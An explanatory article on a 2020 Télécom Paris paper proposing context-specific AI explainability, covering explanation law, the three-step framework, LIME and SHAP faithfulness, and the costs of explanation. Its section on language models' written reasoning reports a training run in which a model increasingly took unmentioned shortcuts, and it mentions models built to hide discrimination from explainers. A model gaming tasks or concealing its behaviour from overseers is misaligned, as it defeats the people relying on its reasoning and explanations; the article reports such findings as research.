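# "Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" (2020): the Télécom Paris framework and its reception

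## The paper and its setting: AI explanation in research and law up to March 2020

Explainability is the extent to which a person can understand an AI system's workings or results. It became a research problem because many systems, especially those built on deep neural networks, learn rules from data and store them as numbers that nobody can interpret directly. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops and tests methods for explaining such systems. Meanwhile, legislators and courts began to demand explanations from public bodies and companies that used these systems to make decisions about people, but usually did not specify what a sufficient explanation should contain.

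In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) ask how much explanation should be given for an AI system, to whom and in what form. The nine authors worked at Télécom Paris, a French engineering school, in fields ranging from applied mathematics and computer science to economics, sociology and law; Winston Maxwell was the lawyer among them. They argue that no single level of explanation suits every system, and propose setting the level case by case in three steps: describing the context, checking what the technical tools allow, and choosing an explanation whose benefits to society exceed its costs.

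### Terms

Suppose a bank's trained model rejects a woman's loan application. A global explanation would describe how the system works as a whole, including what data it takes in, what the bank trained it to predict, and how often it errs. A local explanation would give the reasons for her rejection, for example that her existing debts counted most heavily and that she would have got the loan with lower monthly repayments. An explanation is post hoc if a separate method produces it after training, by probing or approximating the model. For example, if the model is a black box, meaning its inner workings are too complex to follow or are kept secret, the bank can run slightly altered copies of her application through it, see which changes affect the decision, and build an explanation from the results.

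"Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" says that local explainability is "also known as" post hoc explainability. The two often coincide, but an explanation can be either one without the other. The bank could train a small decision tree to imitate its black box across all applications, which would be post hoc and global. The paper's glossary quotes a 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues that describes this procedure. Or the bank could replace the black box with a scorecard that awards points for income, years in work and low debt, with approval at 60 points. An applicant with 52 can see from the card where she lost the missing eight, so she has a local explanation without any post hoc method. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi make the same point about simple linear models in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). Once a company fully discloses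 such a model, people can in principle work out the reasons for a single decision even before the company makes it. The distinction matters in practice because a post hoc explanation may misdescribe the model it approximates, a risk the scorecard does not carry.

"Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. The first term is more common among data scientists and the second in policy documents. Some practitioners, however, use "interpretability" only for an expert's understanding of the whole system and "explainability" for what an end user learns about one decision.

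The authors then place explainability in a hierarchy of related concepts. It is part of transparency, which means only that information is open to scrutiny. A bank that gave the refused applicant its source code would be transparent but would have explained nothing to her, because an explanation has to make the raw information intelligible. Transparency supports traceability, the ability to find where a result came from. Traceability supports auditability, because an auditor has to locate information before evaluating it. Both usually depend on logs, which record what the system did. Accountability, the ability to make someone answer for the system, is at the top of the hierarchy.

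Other writers order the same terms differently. Waltl and Vogl (2018) placed transparency under explainability, while the European Commission (2019) placed explainability and traceability under transparency. "Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" treats these differences as important only as a sign that the field lacks agreed definitions. Its own ordering does have a consequence, because if explanation is a means of holding someone accountable, its value depends on how much it helps with that in a given case, and it becomes reasonable to ask what it costs.

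### Research before 2020

The problem of explaining AI is much older than deep learning. In the 1970s researchers were building expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules written by human specialists. Anyone could read a single rule, but the rules grew so numerous and entangled that users could no longer trace a conclusion back through them, and computer scientists began looking for ways to make the reasoning understandable. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, this work produced the Explainable Expert Systems framework in 1991, which Swartout and colleagues developed within a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

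Neural networks were harder to explain because no person had written their rules. Gerald Peterson warned in 1993 that they would not be used in critical applications unless people trusted them to perform reliably, and that such trust required an understanding of the model's "inner workings". The authors think that this warning still applied in 2020, and that the difficulty of explaining neural networks contributed to the decline of machine-learning research during the so-called AI winters. They mention an error that illustrates Peterson's concern, in which an image classifier trained to tell dogs from wolves mistakes a dog for a wolf just because there is snow in the picture. A good average score on test photographs would not reveal the fault if the wolves in those photographs also stood in snow.

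The authors date the revival of the field to 2016 and give three causes. Deep-learning researchers needed tools to explain the results of many-layered networks. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on the use of personal data, that year, and explanation became a matter of legal and human rights. Industrial firms recognised that they could not build safety-critical systems without explanation, and became interested in hybrid designs that combine machine learning with symbolic rules.

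These causes correspond to different audiences. A manufacturer wants explanations to get a system certified, or to help a radiologist put its output into a clinical context. A person the system has rejected wants grounds to challenge the decision. The authors therefore separate operational needs from legal ones, though they expect some tools to serve both. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Télécom Paris' announcement of the paper, Maxwell, speaking for himself, said that operational requirements are industry's main motivation and differ significantly from legal ones.

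### What the law demanded of public bodies

"Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" divides the law on explanation by who makes the decision. Most democracies require public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they use an algorithm, so that people can contest those decisions. In the United States this duty rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, and in the EU on the rights to an effective remedy and to good administration.

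The most demanding court decision in the paper's survey concerns Houston schoolteachers, whose district ranked them with an algorithmic score. In 2017 a federal court in Texas found that the teachers could not exercise their due process rights without access to the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions behind the scores. Under the court's standard, a teacher had to be able to replicate her own score to check it for errors.

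A Dutch case decided on 5 February 2020, six weeks before the date on the paper, had a similar outcome. The government had used a system called SyRI to predict who was likely to commit social security fraud. The District Court of The Hague asked whether the system was proportionate to its aim. Because nobody explained the risk reports, the people they concerned could not challenge them, and the court could not verify that the system did not discriminate.

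*Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016, asked for much less. A judge had consulted COMPAS, a program that estimates the probability that an offender will commit another crime, when fixing Mr Loomis's sentence. Loomis objected that the system was opaque and racially biased and that he could not see its source code. The court let the sentence stand, on the ground that the score had counted for little beside the other facts, and it did not order disclosure of the code. What it did require was a warning to accompany such scores. The warning had to cover:

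- the population sample behind the scoring system, and the possibility that it does not match the local population;
- the owners' refusal to give access to the source code;
- studies that found the system disproportionately classified minority offenders as high-risk;
- the need to readjust the system as populations change.

"Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" classes this as a duty of global explanation, meant to make judges suitably sceptical. It did not give Loomis the means to recompute his own score, although the Houston court thought due process required this for teachers. The Wisconsin court's reasoning suggests that the duty grows with the algorithm's share in the decision, but leaves open how a defendant could check that the share was small.

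France had gone furthest by statute. Under its code on relations between the public and the administration, the administration must tell a person who asks how and to what degree an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weights in that person's case, and the operations the processing carried out. It must also disclose at the outset that it uses an algorithm, or the decision is void. The Data Protection Act bars the use of sensitive data in decisions based solely on an algorithm and requires the government to "master" the algorithm. The Constitutional Council ruled in June 2018 that this means the government must be able to explain to the individual, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm functioned in his or her case. An algorithm that changes its own rules without the controller's validation does not meet this requirement.

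"Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" concludes that French public bodies could hardly use convolutional neural networks, the usual kind for images, for individual decisions unless they add robust explanation tools. The paper's own evidence makes it doubtful that the tools of 2020 would have been enough. Perturbation methods probe a black box with altered inputs, and the paper says nothing guarantees that the resulting explanation matches the model's real workings. The Council, however, asked for an explanation of how the algorithm functioned. A network that stops learning before the administration uses it would avoid the ban on self-modifying rules, but it would still face this difficulty.

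### What the law demanded of private firms

Companies have no general duty to explain their decisions. A grocery store, in the paper's example, does not have to say why it stopped stocking a brand of potato chips. A duty to explain arises where a firm has market power or where people trust it or depend on it. These duties come from separate laws with different requirements.

American lending law is the clearest example. Regulation B requires a bank that refuses a loan to give the "principal reasons", whether or not it used an algorithm, and to say whether it relied on a credit score. This is in effect a short local explanation. The United States has no general right to explanation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The duty under Regulation B still applies, even though the federal consumer regulator withdrew circulars in May 2025 that had stopped lenders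 from claiming that their models were too complex to explain.

Online platforms fall under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), which Beaudouin and colleagues regard as the most developed attempt so far to write algorithmic explanation into European law (they print its number as 2018/1150). Article 5 requires marketplaces, app stores and search engines to describe the main parameters that determine ranking and why those matter more than others, so that traders gain an "adequate understanding" of how the ranking treats their goods. Platforms need not disclose their algorithms, or information that would let others deceive consumers by manipulating search results. But they may not withhold the main parameters altogether on commercial grounds, and they must base their description on actual data about the parameters' relevance.

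That is global explanation, the only aspect of the regulation that the paper discusses. But article 4 adds a local duty, requiring a marketplace that restricts or suspends a trader's service to give that trader a statement of reasons with the specific facts of the case. These rules were still untested in March 2020 because, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1150*, they were in force from July 2019 but applied only from 12 July 2020.

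"Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" traces the platform rules to competition law, under which a dominant firm must deal with its business partners on objective and transparent terms. In December 2019 the French Competition Authority fined Google €150 million, in part because its terms and conditions were unclear. The platform regulation extends that principle to platforms that are not dominant.

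### The dispute over recital 71

The GDPR applies to companies and public bodies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When such decisions are made, articles 13 to 15 entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Under the contract and consent exceptions, article 22(3) also lets the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

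That list does not include an explanation. The words "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. "Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" quotes the recital and cites it correctly in a footnote, but says that the GDPR "provides" individuals with this right. It does not mention that lawyers had been arguing about this for almost four years.

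Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate in 2016 by asserting that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues answered that it does not. The GDPR mentions such an explanation only in a recital, which can help interpret the articles of an EU law but cannot itself lay down a rule, as the European Court of Justice held in 1989. The European Parliament had proposed putting the right in the binding article, but the negotiators left it in the recital, a choice Wachter and colleagues consider deliberate. They also found no such right in the other articles. A company gives notice under articles 13 and 14 when it obtains the data, usually before any decision exists, so the notice can only describe the system. The right of access in article 15 also applies after a decision, but they inferred from how states and courts had applied the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 data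 protection directive, that it too covers only the system's general functioning. They concluded that the GDPR provides only a "right to be informed".

Selbst and Powles replied later in 2017, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, that articles 13 to 15 already provide a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They argue that information about the logic must be meaningful to the person concerned, who presumably has no technical training, and should at least enable her to use her other rights. The information fails this test if she cannot tell from it whether she has a claim for discrimination. They accept that recital 71 is not binding, but give it a clear role in interpreting the binding articles.

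So the disagreement is over the word "meaningful" and whether a description of a system can explain a decision. It can for simple models, as Wachter and colleagues concede in the case of fully disclosed linear models. That concession weakens their argument from timing. The argument is stronger for black boxes, because the applicant would not learn why she was refused from an outline of a neural network's general logic. On their reading, she would learn less about her refusal in Europe than Regulation B guarantees her in the United States.

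There was little case law on the matter. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, remark that hardly anyone had litigated the corresponding provision of the 1995 directive. Europe's data protection authorities advised organisations to find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm. According to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, even this seems to mean explaining how the system works in general. Two years after the Télécom Paris paper, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) still reported an active academic debate about the recital and found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR. The AI Act and the main court rulings came later.

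### Origin and publication

The paper was the first report of Operational AI Ethics, a Télécom Paris programme that takes a practical, interdisciplinary approach to AI ethics. Télécom Paris presented it as a contribution to the discussion of the European Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence, a consultation document published on 19 February 2020 ahead of possible legislation. The authors cite the White Paper for the view that information about an AI system should fit the context, which is close to their own thesis.

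Three research chairs funded the work: one in digital finance, one in explainable AI for anti-money laundering, and one in data science and AI for industry and services. The partners in the digital finance chair include La Banque Postale and the French bank-card group Cartes Bancaires. The authors disclose this on their first page. The funding is relevant to their main example of what explanation can cost, which is money laundering.

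Beaudouin and colleagues deposited the long version, which SSRN lists at 66 pages, in the French open archive HAL on 12 March 2020; another copy is dated 18 March. Télécom Paris published a news item on 23 April, according to the school's *1st report of the Operational AI Ethics initiative*. A four-page version for a workshop on human-centred AI at the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020), entered HAL on 13 March. It condenses the legal survey to a few paragraphs, repeats the long version's wrong number for the platform regulation, and omits recital 71, stating that the GDPR "requires only" meaningful information about the logic involved.

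## The framework of March 2020: context, technical tools and the form of explanation

The framework has three steps. The first two, on the context and the available tools, provide the inputs for choosing an explanation in the third.

### Step one: the context

Beaudouin and colleagues break the context down into four factors. Their workshop version also indicates what the answers are for.

| Factor | Questions | Use of the answers |
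|---|---|---|
| Audience | Who receives the explanation? How expert are they? How much time do they have? | Sets the level of detail and the timing |
| Impact | What harm could the algorithm cause, and how might an explanation help? | Indicates how much society gains from explaining |
| Regulation | What rules apply? Which fundamental rights does the system affect? | Identifies the legal need and the benefits tied to it |
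| Operational need | How far does the system depend on explanation, for example for safety certification or users' trust? | Helps find solutions that serve operational and legal purposes together |

"Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" treats the audience as one of the most important factors. An expert radiologist may recognise when an analysis tool is likely to go wrong, and so may need less explanation than a novice. A system that advises a person also calls for different explanations than one that decides alone. These needs change over time, because people who work with a reliable system may come to trust it too much.

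The framework has no rule for resolving conflicts between factors. French administrative law, for instance, entitles citizens to the parameters behind a decision and their weights, while the audience factor would suggest a much simpler explanation for most citizens. Step three comes closest to addressing this by allowing an explanation to have several layers.

### Step two: the technical tools

Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish questions about a trained model from questions about how it learned. A bank employee who looks at a flagged payment wants to know which factors led the model to flag it. If those factors seem trivial, she may then ask how the model learned to give them weight. To answer that, she needs to know about the training data and the objective function, the quantity that training is designed to maximise or minimise. The authors think a user or regulator needs to know the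 objective much more than the procedure for reaching it.

Most tools for explaining single decisions are post hoc. One of the earliest is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. Applied to a refused loan application, it works as follows:

1. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, for example with lower debts or a longer time in work.
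2. It runs each copy through the bank's model and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a simple model, such as a linear formula with a few terms, to the weighted results. The terms and their coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *f* is the black box and *π* is the weighting by closeness. *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces the outputs of *f* near the original application, so a small *L* means high local fidelity. *Ω* penalizes the complexity of *g*, for example the number of features it uses. Reducing *Ω* can increase *L*, because a formula with three terms is easy to read but may leave out part of what the black box does.

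Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also fits a simple model to perturbed inputs, but it adds conditions that the explanation must satisfy. One is that the features' contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and a baseline. Only one additive explanation meets all the conditions, and it consists of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose the baseline score is 60, the applicant's debts alone would lower it to 40, her short employment alone would lower it to 50, and the two together lower it to 20. Her debts lower the score by 20 points if they count first and 30 if they count second, an average of 25. Her short employment lowers it by 10 or 20, an average of 15. The two averages add up to the 40 points she lost. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so Kernel SHAP estimates the values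 from a sample of them.

Saliency maps, used mostly for images, measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. In the version that Simonyan and colleagues proposed in 2013, a program computes the gradient of the network's score with respect to every pixel, the rate at which the score for "wolf", say, changes as that pixel changes. Pixels with large gradients stand out on the map. If the snow stands out and the animal does not, the developer has found a fault. The method needs access to the inside of the network, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP only need to query it, so they suit an outside auditor. But they usually work with a simplified version of the input, such as patches of an image instead of pixels. According to "Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability", this makes them much more likely to miss what the original model learned.

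The alternative is explainability by design. The authors connect it with hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with rules or other human knowledge. Télécom Paris sorts the hybrid approaches by the place where they intervene:

- **Inputs.** Human knowledge structures the data before the model receives them. A bank could, for instance, replace a list of raw transactions with the ratio of debts to income, so that any later explanation comes in terms loan officers already use.
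- **The model or its training objective.** Chen and colleagues built a network in 2019 that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with prototype images, which it can then show as its reasons. Zhang and colleagues had changed the training objective in 2018, rewarding each filter in the last layers of an image network for responding to a single place and a single class.
- **Outputs.** Rules that experts have written limit the results the model may give.

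These designs differ in how much they explain. A filter on outputs explains only the results it blocks. The prototype network explains more, although a viewer may still wonder why it rated two patches of an image as similar.

### Step three: the form of the explanation

The workshop version has the fullest list of what a designer can choose to show. The basic form of global explanation is a user's manual, similar to a car manual, which covers such things as what the system is for, how well it performs and when not to use it. Beaudouin and colleagues add that the manual must do more than describe the model as a "neural network that approximates a complicated function". It might state the goal the designers set in training and describe the training data and known biases, with warnings where a bias cannot be corrected. The designer must also decide whether to supply the training data itself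 and the source code. The authors see little value in source code for most audiences, but expect courts and investigators to need it after an accident.

Options for local explanation include saliency maps and counterfactual dashboards, which let people change the inputs and see how the result changes. A refused applicant learns more from trying a different income than a different country of residence, because she may be able to change her income. The paper also describes a use for questions about things she cannot change, since "What would happen if I were male?" may expose discrimination. A layered tool gives the main reasons first and more detail on request, so a citizen could read a two-sentence summary while her lawyer examined the weights. The designer also decides what the decision log records and for how long, and whether people may see the log for their own case.

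### A car that misses a cyclist

"Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" illustrates the importance of audience with the example of a semi-autonomous car that does not slow down for a cyclist. It describes the explanations that the driver and an accident investigator would need, and uses the three steps to show how each need arises.

The driver is supervising the car, probably has no technical training, and has perhaps a second or two to prevent a collision. The short time rules out most of the tools in step two, because she could not read a list of weighted features even if the car could compute one. The paper does not discuss a further difficulty, which is that a car cannot report a cyclist it has failed to detect. It could display the objects it does recognise, so that she notices the cyclist is missing. Or it could use a safety cage, a monitor that raises an alarm when the input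 falls outside the range on which the network is reliable. The paper mentions safety cages elsewhere, as a means of quality control. The output for her is a single message that the car has not recognised the cyclist and that she must intervene.

The investigator has expertise and time. The harm has already happened, but an explanation can help establish who was responsible and prevent a repetition. She can replay the camera images through the model, draw saliency maps, and alter the images to see whether the car would have recognised the cyclist in better light. She can do this only if the manufacturer arranged before the accident to keep a log of what the sensors recorded and, if the model keeps learning in use, a copy of the version that was running. She is given the log, the source code, and the training and test data. "Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" points out that it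 would be unreasonable to expect the driver to understand such material, or to expect engineers to find the fault after being told only that there was an obstacle.

The investigator also needs to do her own analysis. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a carmaker that blames an accident on poor road conditions or human error and omits the vehicle's delayed braking. Every factor it names may be real, but the explanation misleads because the company chose which factors to name.

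### How far the tools can be trusted

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to the reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its result. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg and warns that the two do not always coincide. Researchers commonly test faithfulness by masking the features that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction changes. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) concedes that a post hoc explanation might not match the model. In the framework's second step, however, the designer only examines which tools are available and is not required to measure how faithful they are.

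A direct way to measure this is to apply an explainer to a model simple enough to show exactly how much each factor counts overall. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did so with a heart-disease screening model, comparing the true ranking of factors with the explainers' rankings on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Kernel SHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500, while LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. The paper says LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten strongest factors, though the overlap it reports corresponds to about six correct out of ten. Either way, a bank that gave its customers "principal reasons" of this quality would often give wrong ones.

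Results also depend on the task, so a good result on one system is weak evidence of a good result on another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models that perform about equally well. On a dataset of California house prices, each method failed the faithfulness check in 6% of cases. On a dataset of wine quality, SHAP failed in 26% and LIME in 20%.

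On small models that make decisions from text, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that LIME and Kernel SHAP were consistently more faithful than random rankings and rankings made by removing one feature at a time. The advantage over removing one feature at a time was sometimes modest. On one task, removing the features that LIME ranked highest moved the model's prediction by 4.80 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 4.14 for the simpler method.

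An explanation can also identify the features that matter but misstate their effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features that another program had extracted from a language model's internal activity, then altered those features to measure their actual effects. SHAP's ranking of their importance had a weak to moderate correlation with those effects (0.26 to 0.28), but the study found no significant agreement on their direction. These are not the features of a loan application, so the figures do not carry over to banks, but an applicant who learned that her savings mattered would want to know whether they had counted for or against her.

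Other faults come from the way the methods work. LIME's result depends on which altered copies count as close to the original, and *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) calls both LIME and SHAP "fragile", partly for this reason. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP the more stable of the two in its comparison. But Martens and colleagues point out that SHAP's estimates of which features are "important" to a decision can differ when only the random sample changes. A dishonest company can also exploit the altered copies, which often look unlike any real case. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can detect these copies and produce harmless-looking results for them while discriminating against real people.

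### The written reasoning of language models

The framework predates language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. "Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" observed that models which turn one sequence into another, such as translation programs, were much harder to explain by perturbation. Written reasoning seems to offer a way around this, because the model itself produces an account in plain language. However, this account fits neither of the paper's technical categories, because no separate method produces it after the fact and nothing in the model's structure guarantees that it is faithful.

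*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the model's safety and security in October 2026. The model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), contains evidence on this. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. During the run, terms associated with shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant.

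So the reasoning was informative at first, since it mentioned almost nine in ten shortcuts, but it was never complete, and training made it worse. This bears on the authors' hope that changing the training objective can make models more explainable. The designs they cite reward a model for working in a way people can follow. Training that targets the text of the reasoning instead rewards the model for how its account reads, which can improve without any change in what the model does.

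When a model is released, a developer may also not know how far to trust its reasoning. Cheng notes that, on a benchmark created after its release, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more control over its written reasoning than any current model.

### What this means for step two

The framework is still usable despite this evidence, but step two has to include testing. Faithfulness varies so much between tasks that a designer who picks Kernel SHAP has to test it on her own system, and how good a result she needs depends on the audience from step one. An engineer can use a rough explanation as a hint about where to look for a fault, because she can check it by experiment, but a refused applicant usually has no way to check and may spend a year paying off debts that had little to do with the refusal.

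Counterfactuals are safer in that they can be checked. If a bank says that the model would have approved the loan with monthly repayments €200 lower, anyone with access to the model can run that case. But the counterfactual does not explain why the applicant was below the threshold, and the bank can usually choose among several true ones. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a woman to raise her income and borrow less, and conceals that the model would also have approved her had she been a man.

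If no post hoc tool passes the test, the designer has to return to the choice of model. In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue that policy makers should distinguish built-in from post hoc explainability, especially for high-risk uses. They run a machine-learning company and present a new technique for explainable models in an appendix, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. The heart-disease test still supports their distinction, because nobody has to estimate a factor's importance when the model's structure reveals it. The choice is harder when a high-impact system has neither a faithful post hoc tool nor an adequate simpler model. Step one would then call for a detailed explanation that step two cannot supply, and the framework gives no guidance on whether to deploy the system anyway.

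### Where the choice is made

Beaudouin and colleagues want operators to make these choices in an AI impact assessment. They follow a proposal by Yeung and colleagues (2019), modelled on the "safety case" that regulators require for offshore oil rigs. The operator lists everything that could go wrong, including harm to society and the environment, and calculates each risk by multiplying the severity of the harm by its probability. It then proposes measures to reduce each risk to an acceptable level.

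Explanation is one of the measures an operator can use to reduce risk. The operator might offer a counterfactual dashboard to a citizen who could not otherwise understand or challenge a decision, or put a recorder in a car so that a court has the logs it needs to find the cause of an accident. The user's manual carries a warning about any remaining risk. This arrangement ties every explanation to a specific harm. It also provides a natural place for the missing test of faithfulness, because an operator who relies on an explanation to reduce a risk can fairly be asked to show that it is accurate.

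For risky systems, the operator would have to convince an independent body, such as a safety or AI ethics regulator, that it had considered all the risks and that its measures were sufficient. The regulator would stress-test the assessment and could improve the measures, which would then bind the operator. It could later audit the operator and impose penalties.

The authors doubt that less risky systems justify an outside review. They propose instead internal committees of machine-learning specialists and experts in the relevant field, which would examine a system before it goes into use and handle contentious cases afterwards. They do not say who decides which systems count as risky. If operators decide, they have an obvious reason to choose the internal committee over an outside review.

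## The paper's economics: seven costs weighed against benefits

An operator who prepares an impact assessment still has to decide how much explanation is enough, and Beaudouin and colleagues treat this as an economic decision. Hidden discrimination and losses of privacy often hurt people who neither sell nor buy the AI system. Sellers and buyers tend to ignore such harms, which economists call externalities, so they provide less explanation than would be best for society. Beaudouin and colleagues conclude that the law has to require explanation. Because the law often imposes only the principle, they propose comparing costs and benefits to decide the form and level of detail.

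### Sources of the method

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, had already argued that explanations "are not free". A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. The medical profession therefore asks new graduates to explain their decisions to senior doctors but spares experienced doctors, who make fewer errors and whose time is worth more. In this account, society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when knowing whether it was wrong is useful, and when there is some reason to suspect that it was.

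Beaudouin and colleagues borrow the example of a smart toaster from the same work. Few people would want an explanation of why the bread is ready, but if the manufacturer had to build one in, the engineering work or the legal risk might lead it to drop the feature.

The method for weighing the costs comes from Maxwell's *Smart(er) Internet Regulation Through Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), which dealt with laws that enlist search engines, access providers and other intermediaries against harmful content, such as illegal gambling. Under the method in its chapter *A methodology for assessing regulatory options*, policymakers compare each measure with a baseline in which the state does nothing. They estimate its benefits and its direct and indirect costs, including harm to fundamental rights, and select the one or two measures with the highest net benefit. They then eliminate any that violate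 fixed constraints, and an independent institution reviews the result.

The 2020 paper keeps the cost categories, the scoring and the independent review, but its account of the economics omits the baseline, which is what firms would explain without a legal duty. Firms explain some things anyway, to get a system certified or to win users' trust, so only the benefits of additional explanations should be attributed to the duty.

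### The seven costs

| Cost | How it arises | The paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers must build the explanation into the system, and no single method suits every application | France demands more of government algorithms than other countries may, so one design may not serve everywhere |
| Lost accuracy | Users may prefer a weaker model because they can explain it | Banks forgo better detection of laundered money |
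| Decision logs | Storage costs money and keeps personal data in existence | An airport gate that stores nothing cannot explain a refusal |
| Trade secrets | Forced disclosure interferes with property and can weaken competition | Suppliers of data services reveal what kinds of algorithms they use |
| Conflict with security and other policies | People can use an explanation to evade or manipulate the system | Criminals reverse-engineer a fraud detector |
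| Reduced freedom in later decisions | A reason given once implies a rule for the next case | A decision-maker is stuck with an earlier explanation when a new case calls for a different rule |
| Slower innovation | Explanation is one more requirement to meet before launch | Firms develop products too quickly for their legal departments to give input |

These costs fall on different people. The operator pays for design and storage, while the public suffers from lost accuracy and weaker security. The loss of a trade secret may not be a cost to society. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares COMPAS, the proprietary program in the *Loomis* case, with a model that consists of three short rules, based mainly on age and past offences. The two predict reoffending equally well, but Rudin sees no clear way to make money from the simple one.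 If courts switched to it, the supplier of COMPAS would lose revenue without any loss of accuracy for the courts. A calculation of social costs should leave out that revenue and count only the loss of any useful product it would have financed.

The list is also incomplete. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, points out that generating each explanation uses computing power and energy, which cloud providers charge for. Reading explanations also takes users effort, sometimes more than they are worth.

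Another cost is misplaced trust. Astrid Bertrand, whose thesis Maxwell directed, had a chatbot recommend life insurance to 256 volunteers and sometimes made it propose and justify an unsuitable product. According to *XAI-4-AML Chair* (2025), an article from Carnot TSN, the research institute that Télécom Paris belongs to, the explanations did not help the volunteers notice the bad advice, and the conversation increased their trust in the chatbot.

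### Decision logs

A log is one of the simplest ways to explain a decision afterwards, but "Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" predicts that storage will be among the largest costs of local explanations. The paper compares this with the rules in some countries that require telephone and internet companies to keep connection records for up to two years, which is already expensive. AI systems could produce much more data. In 2017, two robotics researchers proposed a recorder like the one in an aircraft. In an autonomous car, such a recorder could hold only the last three hours of driving.

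Logs also conflict with European data protection law, which generally requires operators to delete personal data as soon as possible after using them. One example in the paper is an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph. In Europe such a gate should generally store no personal data, including the reason it found no match, so a traveller it refuses may never learn why. It is also hard to test whether the gate rejects people with some skin colours more often than others.

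In 2014, however, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep traffic data for up to two years, because it interfered disproportionately with privacy. An operator who wants to keep AI logs therefore has to ask whether a less intrusive measure would do. The gate could show the traveller the reason on the spot, for instance that the light was poor, and then delete it. Its operator could test for bias with volunteers who agree to have their images stored, but such a trial would not reproduce the real border conditions that the paper proposes to test.

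### Accuracy and money laundering

"Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability" uses the detection of criminal money as its main example of lost accuracy. It cites a 2017 report by Europol, the EU's police agency, for estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of global GDP and that the authorities seize less than 1% of them. A 2018 report by the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, named explainability as one reason banks did not introduce better AI detection. The paper warns against insisting on fully explainable models here, since even a small rise in the detection rate could bring enormous benefits.

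In May 2025, Carnot TSN put the share of funds seized at 5%. That figure includes terrorist financing and has no source, so it does not prove that detection has improved. The low share also does not show how much a better model would recover, because criminals spread their money over several banks, each of which sees only part of the pattern, and staff must work through many alerts, most of them false.

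The article also describes a more specific obstacle than explainability. Banks must map the risks their customers pose and show that they have a predefined scenario for each. A machine-learning model instead detects abnormal behaviour without a list of scenarios. It could give a good reason for every alert, for example that someone whose job does not involve cash has deposited €10,000, and still not meet this requirement. Some of the lost accuracy that the authors attribute to explanation may therefore result from how regulators check the system.

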